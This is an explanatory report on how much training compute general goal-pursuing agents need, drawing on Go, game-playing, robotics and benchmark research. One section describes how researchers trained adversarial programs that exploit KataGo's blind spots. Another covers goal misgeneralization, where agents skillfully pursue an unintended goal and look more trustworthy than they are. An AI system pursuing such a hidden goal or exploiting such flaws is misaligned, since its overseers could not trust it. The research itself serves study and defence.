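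A more basic problem is that something short can still be hard to find. A 20-digit combination takes a few seconds to write down, but guessing it at one try per second could take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, the size of the genome limits how much information natural selection produced, but not how many failed animals it took to produce it. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built artificial networks in which a compact set of rules, like a genome, generates a much larger set of connections, but they still had to train the rules.

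### A bound on size and a looser one on cost

Bumblebees show that a system with about a million neurons can pursue a goal over many steps, remember where food is for more than a week and sometimes find a new way to get it. If Carlsmith's method is roughly right, 10¹¹ FLOP/s is enough to run such a system. The true minimum could be much lower, since a bee's brain also has to control six legs and four wings, and may not do so efficiently. A limit on running speed strict enough to exclude a bee-sized system would also exclude gaming computers.

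The upper bound on the compute needed to find such a system is so loose that it's almost useless. A process like natural selection can do it with around 10⁴¹ FLOP, and better methods must need less, but we can't tell from the animals how much less. Artificial controllers are better evidence, because we know how much compute it took to train them. RAPTOR, which can fly many different drones to a chosen position, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A bee does far more than that, and nobody has trained a machine to do everything a bee does. The compute needed to do so is probably between those two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 10²³.

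## Fixed goals in a fixed domain and new goals in new environments

The designers of Swift and of the Go and Stratego programs decided before training what each system would observe, which actions it could take and what counted as success. These agents do fixed goal pursuit, which means they pursue one goal in one domain, both chosen in advance. Flexible goal pursuit means reaching new goals in unfamiliar surroundings, where the agent has to find out what situation it is in, what its actions do and, if nobody tells it, what counts as success.

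A delivery robot in a hospital it has never seen, for example, would have to discover where the corridors lead and whether the elevator responds to its signal. It needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such knowledge may include the structure of an environment, how its state changes and what actions lead to. Swift's designers wrote most of this knowledge into the simulator, so training only had to turn it into good flying.

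Aguirre defines narrow AI partly by its need to be retrained for each new task. Retraining a controller like Swift is quick, but it can substitute for flexibility only if someone notices that the task has changed and prepares the new training.

### How superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents

Even in a fixed domain, an agent can meet situations that its training didn't prepare it for. KataGo plays Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs. Such a program is called an adversarial policy, because it has learned to exploit one opponent rather than to play the game well.

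The attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started out random, so the researchers first matched it with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. This weakness was close to a technicality, and a simple rule about when KataGo may pass removed it.

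The second attacker, which trained against the version with that rule, found a more serious flaw. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of its games even when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" (steps of search) per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

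People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its practice games. The old attacker soon lost almost every game. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

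Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach of practicing from ring positions, which by then had gone on much longer. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighboring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New attackers beat all three:

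| Defense | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | — | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | — | 65,536 | 78% |

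The defenses did help. The attack that used less compute against the nine-round program won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. Most of the successful attacks still involved rings of stones, which human players handle easily once they know about them.

Since changing the type of network didn't remove the flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. Go's rules never change, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and an unusual opponent can steer the program into ones its training didn't prepare it for. KataGo still plays to win in those positions, but it misjudges which stones are safe.

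The compute used to train game-playing agents gives excellent play against opponents who are trying to play well, but reliable play against any opponent may take much more. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, and the defender was still vulnerable afterwards. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with far more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical. The newest KataGo version in these tests is from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

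### When an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also understand how its surroundings work but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the standard example comes from CoinRun, the coin-collecting video game that Hilton and colleagues also used. The character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which in the normal version is always at the far right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on that version and then put the coin in other places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

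The reward was for getting the coin, but during training an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same way as one whose goal was to reach the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common, so the fix needs little extra compute. But the designers have to know which two things coincide in their training, and a messier environment than CoinRun may have thousands of such pairs.

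In unfamiliar levels, these agents kept their skill but used it to pursue a goal nobody had given them. That is more concerning than if they had merely got worse. In a fixed domain, the difference between that goal and the intended one may never show, which is one reason an agent trained with little compute can look more trustworthy than it is.

### Driving as a task that only looks narrow

Driving is a fixed domain most of the time, with a clear goal, a few controls and a rulebook. But almost anything can turn up on a road, and what a self-driving car should do depends on what the thing is and what it will do next. The car can drive over a plastic bag but should avoid a rock of the same size. A ball rolling into the street suggests that a child may follow, and a police officer's hand signal overrides a green light. People know these things from living in the world rather than from driving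 lessons.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which any adult knows they sometimes do. The board put the main blame on the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone.

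Developers can respond by giving the car more knowledge or by limiting the situations it faces. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers, so reliable driving doesn't require a system that can also write essays. But Waymo limits where its cars operate, maps those areas in detail, and has staff who can advise the software in ambiguous situations. People therefore supply part of the range of knowledge and skills that driving requires. It is still an open question how much of that range a car would need to have itself to drive anywhere without that help.

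### Why flexible agents must know their environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals in an environment, an observer can work out how that environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. An agent this flexible must therefore have learned how the environment behaves, even if nobody built a world model into it.

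Their world model is a list of probabilities. P_ss′(a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities don't change. The agent has at least two actions, and some series of actions can take it from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
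- A user can give the agent many different goals. Each is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen and the living room in either order and then returning to the charger. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence, which is three in this case.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of zero.

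If P̂ is the observer's estimate of one of these probabilities and P is the true value, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate gets more accurate as the agent fails less or can reach deeper goals. For an outcome that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
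| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals a thousand steps deep must have about as accurate a model of its environment as a very good agent pursuing goals a hundred steps deep. Long plans require an accurate model because errors add up over the steps.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose pushing a stuck door opens it 70% of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times in ten pushes, or it opens more than r times. The agent can't change the odds, so the best it can do is choose the more likely option. The researchers design the goals so that the agent's actions reveal its choice.

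When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches sides at 7, and the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. The observer only needs to know what the agent would do, so nobody has to push a door. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two sides are almost even, which makes the switching point less clear, but longer series of pushes make the estimate more precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole world model.

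Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. If every goal concerns the immediate result of the next action, an agent needs to know only which action is best. It can know that pushing a door works better than pulling it without knowing whether pushing works 70% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

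The theorem doesn't cover Swift either, because nobody can give Swift a different goal, even though it probably looks further ahead than human pilots do. An agent with one goal can ignore everything that doesn't affect that goal. The theorem therefore makes precise how flexible and fixed goal pursuit differ. A flexible agent needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but an agent with a fixed goal may need much less.

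No real agent does well at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested a case that breaks their assumptions. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate in the formula.

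An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned about rare events, which matters for tasks like driving, where rare events are the ones that kill people. Suppose an event happens once in a thousand times and a perfect agent handles goals up to depth 101. The theorem then allows an error of up to about 0.0045 in the event's estimated probability, which is more than four times the true probability.

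### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets a minimum for how much an agent must know about its environment, but it doesn't give the number of operations needed to learn it. The test environment has at most 2,000 probabilities (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible outcomes), so an agent can be fully flexible there after very little training. The training compute needed for flexibility depends on how much there is to know and how efficiently the agent learns it. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent for a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. That supports the claim that generality takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't give an amount in FLOP.

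The knowledge also doesn't have to be in the network's parameters. The proof depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent that consulted a database before acting would pass the same test. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The original proof requires the agent to see the full state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to agents that see only part of it. Earlier, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned approximately what causes what.

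Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. In a building where the lights and the heating always come on together, a robot can predict both without knowing whether one controls the other. But to adapt after an electrician rewires the heating, the robot needs to know which, if either, controls the other.

The theorem implies that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, which is reassuring for safety. It is also worrying, because an accurate world model is useful for almost any goal. The proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals, so training an agent on such a set could in principle give it what it needs to pursue goals outside its training.

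### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

The theorem concerns agents that already know their environment and receive their goal from someone else. A test called ARC-AGI-3 removes both advantages. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games, 25 of them public and the rest private. Each game has several levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

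The instructions to an AI model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They don't explain what the keys do or what winning means in that game. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar objects such as keys and flowers. They assume only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. Knowing a subject such as chemistry gives a model no obvious advantage. This makes the test unusually relevant to compute caps, because it separates the ability to adapt from world knowledge.

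Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level the first time they saw it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Many of the games were finished by six or more people.

The score rewards learning quickly. For each completed level, it is

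S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Here h is the number of actions taken by roughly the middle performer among the humans who finished the level, and a is the number taken by the AI system. A system that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the typical human.

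### From small learners to frontier models

In 2025 the foundation ran a preview competition with six games. Small systems built for the purpose did better than agents based on frontier language models. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned during play which actions changed the screen, so it could avoid the others. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the third-place entry, which needed no training. It kept a map of the screens it had visited and systematically tried actions it hadn't used yet.

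The preview's rules suited this approach because they ranked entries by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. The 2026 version squares the penalty for extra actions and stops slow agents early, so an agent can no longer win by trying nearly everything. The small entries are good evidence that exploration takes little training compute, but weaker evidence about how much is needed to work out a new game as quickly as a person does.

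When the full test came out in March 2026, frontier models couldn't reliably get past the tutorials, despite training on a large part of the internet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. A model that matched the human standard on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

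Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game.

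Custom-built systems have also done well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a July 2026 entry with a self-reported score of 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986. Tycho combines a language model with a program that serves as an explicit world model. It tests the program against what has happened in the game, then uses it to plan. ARC Prize doesn't treat such scores as evidence of general ability, because the public games are easier and developers can study them in advance. In one public game, a harness designed by researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

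### What the rising scores say about compute

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took about six months. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would have only about doubled in size in that time, so a larger run is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The score also exaggerates the change somewhat, because a model that gets slightly quicker can go from being cut off on a level to finishing it, and the squared formula then magnifies further gains.

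Some of the improvement could come from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, either deliberately or by accident. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the tests. To make such practice less useful for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and based them on different rules. But a developer could still generate many similar games for training.

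Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it, though its training was the same. This is the clearest evidence that training compute alone doesn't determine this kind of flexibility.

The scores still don't show that flexibility requires little training compute. The test leaves out world knowledge by design, which should give small systems their best chance, yet every high score on the private games has come from a large language model. Companies may have put more effort into those models than anyone has put into a small general game player. Or an agent may learn to handle unfamiliar situations only after training on many different ones.

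## Agents trained across many generated environments

A reinforcement learner can practice in a huge number of situations if a program generates them. Researchers call this training open-ended when the supply of tasks never runs out and keeps pace with the agent's progress. The goal is to train general agents directly, without the enormous body of text that a language model learns from. If this could be done with moderate compute, a compute cap set at the level of frontier language models would not cover these agents.

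### How the training works

The best-known example is XLand, a simulator built by DeepMind. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in it by repeating four steps:

1. Generate a world. A program lays out floors and ramps, then places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. The objects obey simulated physics, so a sphere rolls down a slope.
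2. Generate a game. Each player gets a goal made of simple relations such as near, on, holding and seeing. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay unseen.
3. Select the task. The agent tries the task ten times, and so does a control program that acts at random. The task goes into training only if the random program does badly and the agent does reliably better, but not yet well.
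4. Train the agent on the selected tasks by reinforcement learning, then generate more.

The thresholds for "too easy" and "too hard" also change during training. Several agents train together, each with its own thresholds for selecting tasks. From time to time, a copy of a better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaces a worse one. When the group has finished training, a new generation starts by imitating the group's best agent and then plays against that agent.

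At first an agent may never reach its goal by chance, so the first two generations instead earned reward for achieving a goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again, which encouraged them to move things around. Selecting the right tasks mattered even more. Without step 3, a later generation's score on the tasks it found harder fell by about 65%.

XLand can generate more than 10¹⁶ layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles, and more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. It is less varied than these numbers suggest, because the games combine about 200 relations among a few kinds of object, and holding a yellow sphere counts as a different goal from holding a purple one. Stooke and colleagues themselves expect color to make almost no difference to a task's difficulty.

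### What the XLand agents did in unfamiliar tasks

The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal, but it isn't told when it is earning reward. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 1,678 combinations of world and game that it hadn't trained on, each with seven sets of partners or opponents. The fifth generation of the agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. The other tasks, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up, were impossible even for a person.

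Earning some reward is a weak test, because the agent needs to be in the right position for only a moment. The researchers also scored the agent against the best known mixture of trained agents for each game, and its median score was 112% of that standard. The standard is based on other agents from the same project, so the score doesn't measure how close the agent came to perfect play.

The researchers' 42 handwritten tasks are easier to interpret. They include versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, which the agent played competently without having trained on either. In another task, the agent had to reach an object on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation the world generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab with a gadget and climbed up. It may have been trying to make a ramp, or it may just have learned to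 move objects around when it was stuck.

When a chasm separated the agent from its goal, it fell in and couldn't get out. None of its training worlds had contained a place with no escape, so it had never needed to avoid one. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, and when it had to lure another player to a particular floor.

A little more training often helped the general agent. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, it earned 39% of the maximum conceivable reward with no extra training and 77% after 100 million more steps, which took about half an hour. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps earned about 9%. With extra training, the general agent even learned to lure the other player in an easier version of that task. Its broad training had given it skills it could reuse, at least in worlds with the same physics and controls.

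### AdA and worlds with hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next system, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which had to discover how a world works as well as how to reach a goal in it. AdA's version of XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and adds rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The simulator can hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment.

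AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so training rewards it for using early attempts to find out what later ones require. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and all further learning happens in its memory. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn.

In a typical unfamiliar task, AdA combines objects until it finds the pair that works, then gets faster at collecting them. More attempts improved its score on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 tasks written by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although some players had trouble with a lagging display.

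People could still solve some tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in its training tasks. Human demonstrations helped with some tasks but couldn't make up for the limits of the tasks AdA had trained on.

DeepMind also varied the number of training tasks. Agents did better after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks where they were weakest. The larger of the two networks tested gained more from the larger pool. Across seven network sizes, larger networks did better for the same number of training steps, though the largest wasn't always the best use of a fixed amount of compute. So the breadth of agents' abilities in this simulator depends on scale, but the scale is small by the standards of language models.

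### The compute behind XLand and AdA

The largest AdA had 533 million parameters. The single-player version had 353 million and trained for about five weeks, including a week for a smaller network that it imitated at first. It used 64 of Google's TPUv3 processors, each of which can perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Running all of them at top speed for the whole time gives a ceiling:

64 × 1.2 × 10¹⁴ × 3.0 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

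The rule of six operations per parameter gives a much lower figure. AdA trained for 100 billion steps:

6 × 3.53 × 10⁸ × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is too low because the part of a network that processes images typically uses each parameter many times per image. The true figure is probably between the two.

Each of the earlier XLand agents used eight TPUv3s and processed about 50,000 observations per second. According to DeepMind's announcement, an agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, which would take about 46 days at that speed. This puts the ceiling on training compute at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for one agent, or 3 × 10²² for a group of eight. If the TPU counts refer to boards of four chips rather than single chips, these ceilings and AdA's would be four times higher.

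Even with that correction, AdA took less than one five-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The upper bound for AdA is also lower than Epoch AI's figure for AlphaStar, which plays only StarCraft. So training an agent to adapt to billions of small puzzles doesn't have to take more compute than training one to master a single hard game.

These calculations leave out the simulator, which ran alongside the networks and provided the experience they trained on. An XLand agent makes 7.5 observations per second of game time, so 200 billion steps amount to about 850 years of play.

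### Learning inside a model of the world

XLand's designers had to write the physics, the objects and the grammar of goals by hand. A newer approach learns the simulator from video. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learns to play the building and survival game Minecraft inside such a simulator.

Its first network compresses video frames into short lists of numbers. A second network learns to predict the next frame's list from the earlier ones and the player's actions. The agent then learns to imitate human players, and finally practices by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions, without playing the real game. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated to cover later work) reports that the world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, labeled with the keys and mouse movements, and that it runs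 more slowly than those of earlier Dreamer systems.

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps such as making successively better tools, although it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. Minecraft is far richer than XLand, and its landscapes differ every time. But it is still one game, and Dreamer 4 doesn't show that practice there prepares an agent for another game, let alone for a real kitchen. Any count of Dreamer 4's compute should include the video model, because the agent practiced inside it.

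Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates many kinds of worlds. A user describes a place in words, and the model produces it frame by frame as the user moves around. Such a model could let open-ended training go beyond a fixed set of shapes and colors. When Genie 3 was announced, though, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes and allowed a limited range of actions. An agent trained in them might also learn to rely on the model's mistakes, just as a drone controller can learn to rely on errors in its simulator. The compute used to train Genie 3 would also count toward the total needed to train any agent that depended on it.

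### Breadth from a language model

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 works in several 3D games, but it starts from a model that is already trained. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, built it from a small version of Gemini, Google's language model, which also handles images. They trained it further on recordings of people playing. It sees the screen, controls a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language.

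SIMA 2 can carry out instructions in games that it didn't train on, and DeepMind has also tried it in worlds generated by Genie 3. In an unfamiliar game, Gemini can propose tasks and judge SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 then learns from those attempts. This is the XLand cycle with a language model in place of the hand-written grammar of goals. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 still had trouble with long tasks and precise movements, and that it could remember only its most recent play.

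SIMA 2's environments are more varied than AdA's, because commercial games differ in their rules, graphics and purposes. But most of them have trees, doors, tools and enemies, which Gemini had learned about before SIMA 2's game training began. SIMA 2's results therefore can't show how much of its ability came from playing the games and how much came from Gemini.

Google hasn't published the training compute for this version of Gemini. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from 2024. If the model inside SIMA 2 took even a tenth of that, it used about 70 times the upper bound on AdA's training compute before any game training. Counting only the game training would greatly understate the compute behind SIMA 2's generality.

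### Why robot hands need more than compute

Generated environments can prepare a machine for the real world when the task is narrow. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widening the range of simulated conditions whenever the hand did well. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers have since tried to build models that can handle many objects and household tasks, usually starting with a model trained on images and text.

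In August 2025, these models were still trained with much less compute than frontier language models. Epoch AI fitted one trend to the largest manipulation models and another to the largest AI models of all kinds. The trends were at 2.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the robot models used about 1% as much compute. The robots struggled with both generality and dexterity. The table shows some of the figures, with the last column calculated from them.

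| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand | OpenAI | 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002% |
| Gato | Google DeepMind | 2022 | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 0.0008% |
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.02% |
| Helix | Figure AI | 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
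| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |

The figures include the compute used to train any language or image model whose parameters affect the robot's actions. PaLM-SayCan's total, for example, is almost entirely the compute used to train PaLM, a language model that it uses unchanged. Training on robot tasks takes far less compute. Among ten models that Epoch AI examined more closely, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for robot-specific training, about 10²³ FLOP.

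The figures don't include the compute used to generate training data. NVIDIA's Cosmos video models produced data for the first version of GR00T, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 20 times the 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP counted for the robot model. AlphaGo Zero's practice games raised the same counting problem.

The 1% figure is also rough. The robot trend's uncertainty range is 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had to leave out many models whose compute it couldn't estimate well. One was Google's Gemini Robotics, which is built on Gemini. If its compute were counted the same way, the total would include Gemini's and might be well above the trend. Epoch AI looked for evidence of larger training runs and found nothing convincing, but the gap may be a better measure of robot-specific training than of everything that goes into the best robots.

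Some of the strongest robotic manipulation systems come from companies that also train frontier models, so Epoch AI doubts that a lack of computing power is holding these systems back. Based on conversations with robotics experts and on public comments, it thinks the main constraint is a shortage of robot data, though hardware may also play a part. Data on what people's hands feel and do can't be downloaded in bulk the way text can.

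*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) explains why robot data grows so slowly. People often collect it by steering a robot through a task, so each robot yields less than 24 hours of data a day. An XLand agent got through 24 hours of game time in about 13 seconds. Simulation can supply robot data much faster, but policies trained in it often do worse in the real world because contact, friction and clutter are hard to simulate. Drones in flight avoid most of this problem because they don't touch other objects.

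### Whether more data and compute would help

Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics. They looked for experiments that measured how often the robot succeeded as the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute varied. They conclude that performance improves as a power law with all three, and faster than it does in language tasks. They judge current performance to be often moderate to poor, but they expect more data and compute to improve it significantly.

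The evidence is much better for data than for compute. The review found 147 usable experiments on data and 43 on model size, but all 24 on compute came from a single paper. Success rates also depend on the tasks each team chose, and teams may be less likely to report results when a larger model did no better.

One of the earlier studies they describe varied the number of objects and environments in the training data for a single task. The exponents ranged from −0.446 to −0.844. If they apply to the robot's shortfall from perfect performance, ten times as much variety would remove 64% to 86% of the shortfall. A well-known estimate of the data exponent for language models is −0.076, so ten times as much text reduces prediction error by only 16%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because a small change in prediction error can make a large difference to what a language model can do.

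The same study found that the variety of objects and environments mattered more than the number of demonstrations. This fits the results from AdA, which gained from a larger pool of tasks. It also suggests that a robotics company with a hundred times the compute, but recordings from the same few kitchens, would waste much of that compute. Epoch AI points out that if varied data became plentiful, developers could quickly use their spare compute and robots might improve fast.

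### Breadth over variations of one world

XLand and AdA show that moderate compute is enough to train agents that pursue goals they haven't met before, and AdA can work out hidden rules within minutes. This is flexible goal pursuit by any reasonable definition, and training these agents probably took less compute than training AlphaStar. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that such agents must model their environment, but XLand contains little to model.

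But these tasks are mostly variations of one world. XLand and AdA belong at level 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale (a family of related tasks) rather than level 3 (several different domains). The physics, controls and kinds of object stay the same from one task to the next. The agents often failed when a task broke an assumption that held throughout training, such as that every pit has a way out, and training on many more tasks of the same kind wouldn't teach them to handle a pit without one.

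The systems with broader competence, SIMA 2 and the more general robot models, were built on models trained on text, images or video. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3's private games also came from language models. So there is good evidence that moderate compute can produce adaptability within a small world, but little evidence that it can produce competence across many different worlds.

This may reflect the available training worlds more than a law about compute. An agent trained only in XLand could never learn about money or medicine, however long it trained, because XLand contains neither. Text covers both and is a far more varied source of training than any simulator so far. A much more varied simulator might let a small agent become more general, but someone would first have to build in that variety, by hand or by training a model such as Genie 3.

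## What it costs a model to store knowledge of the world

A model has to store what it learns from text in its parameters. Storing more facts takes more parameters, and each extra parameter adds arithmetic for every training token. So if researchers know how much information a parameter can hold, they can estimate how much training compute it takes to learn a given body of knowledge.

### Measuring what a parameter can hold

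Stored knowledge can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It's hard to count the bits of fact in ordinary text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up facts whose bits they could count. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, choosing each one's gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one person's details takes 47.6 bits.

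The program turned the details into short English biographies with varied wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of GPT-2's design on nothing else. They then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct names and details, ignoring the filler words around them. If we leave out the names, the number of bits stored per parameter is:

R = n × (47.6 − u) / N

Here n is the number of people, N is the number of parameters, and u is the average number of bits of uncertainty the model still has about a person's details. A model that has learned nothing has a u of 47.6 and stores zero bits.

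Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and none stored more than 2.3. Network depth and width made little difference. After training on each fact only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Each of these exposures can use different wording, and the variety matters. In earlier work by the same researchers, a model that saw each biography in only one wording could repeat it but could almost never answer questions about it.

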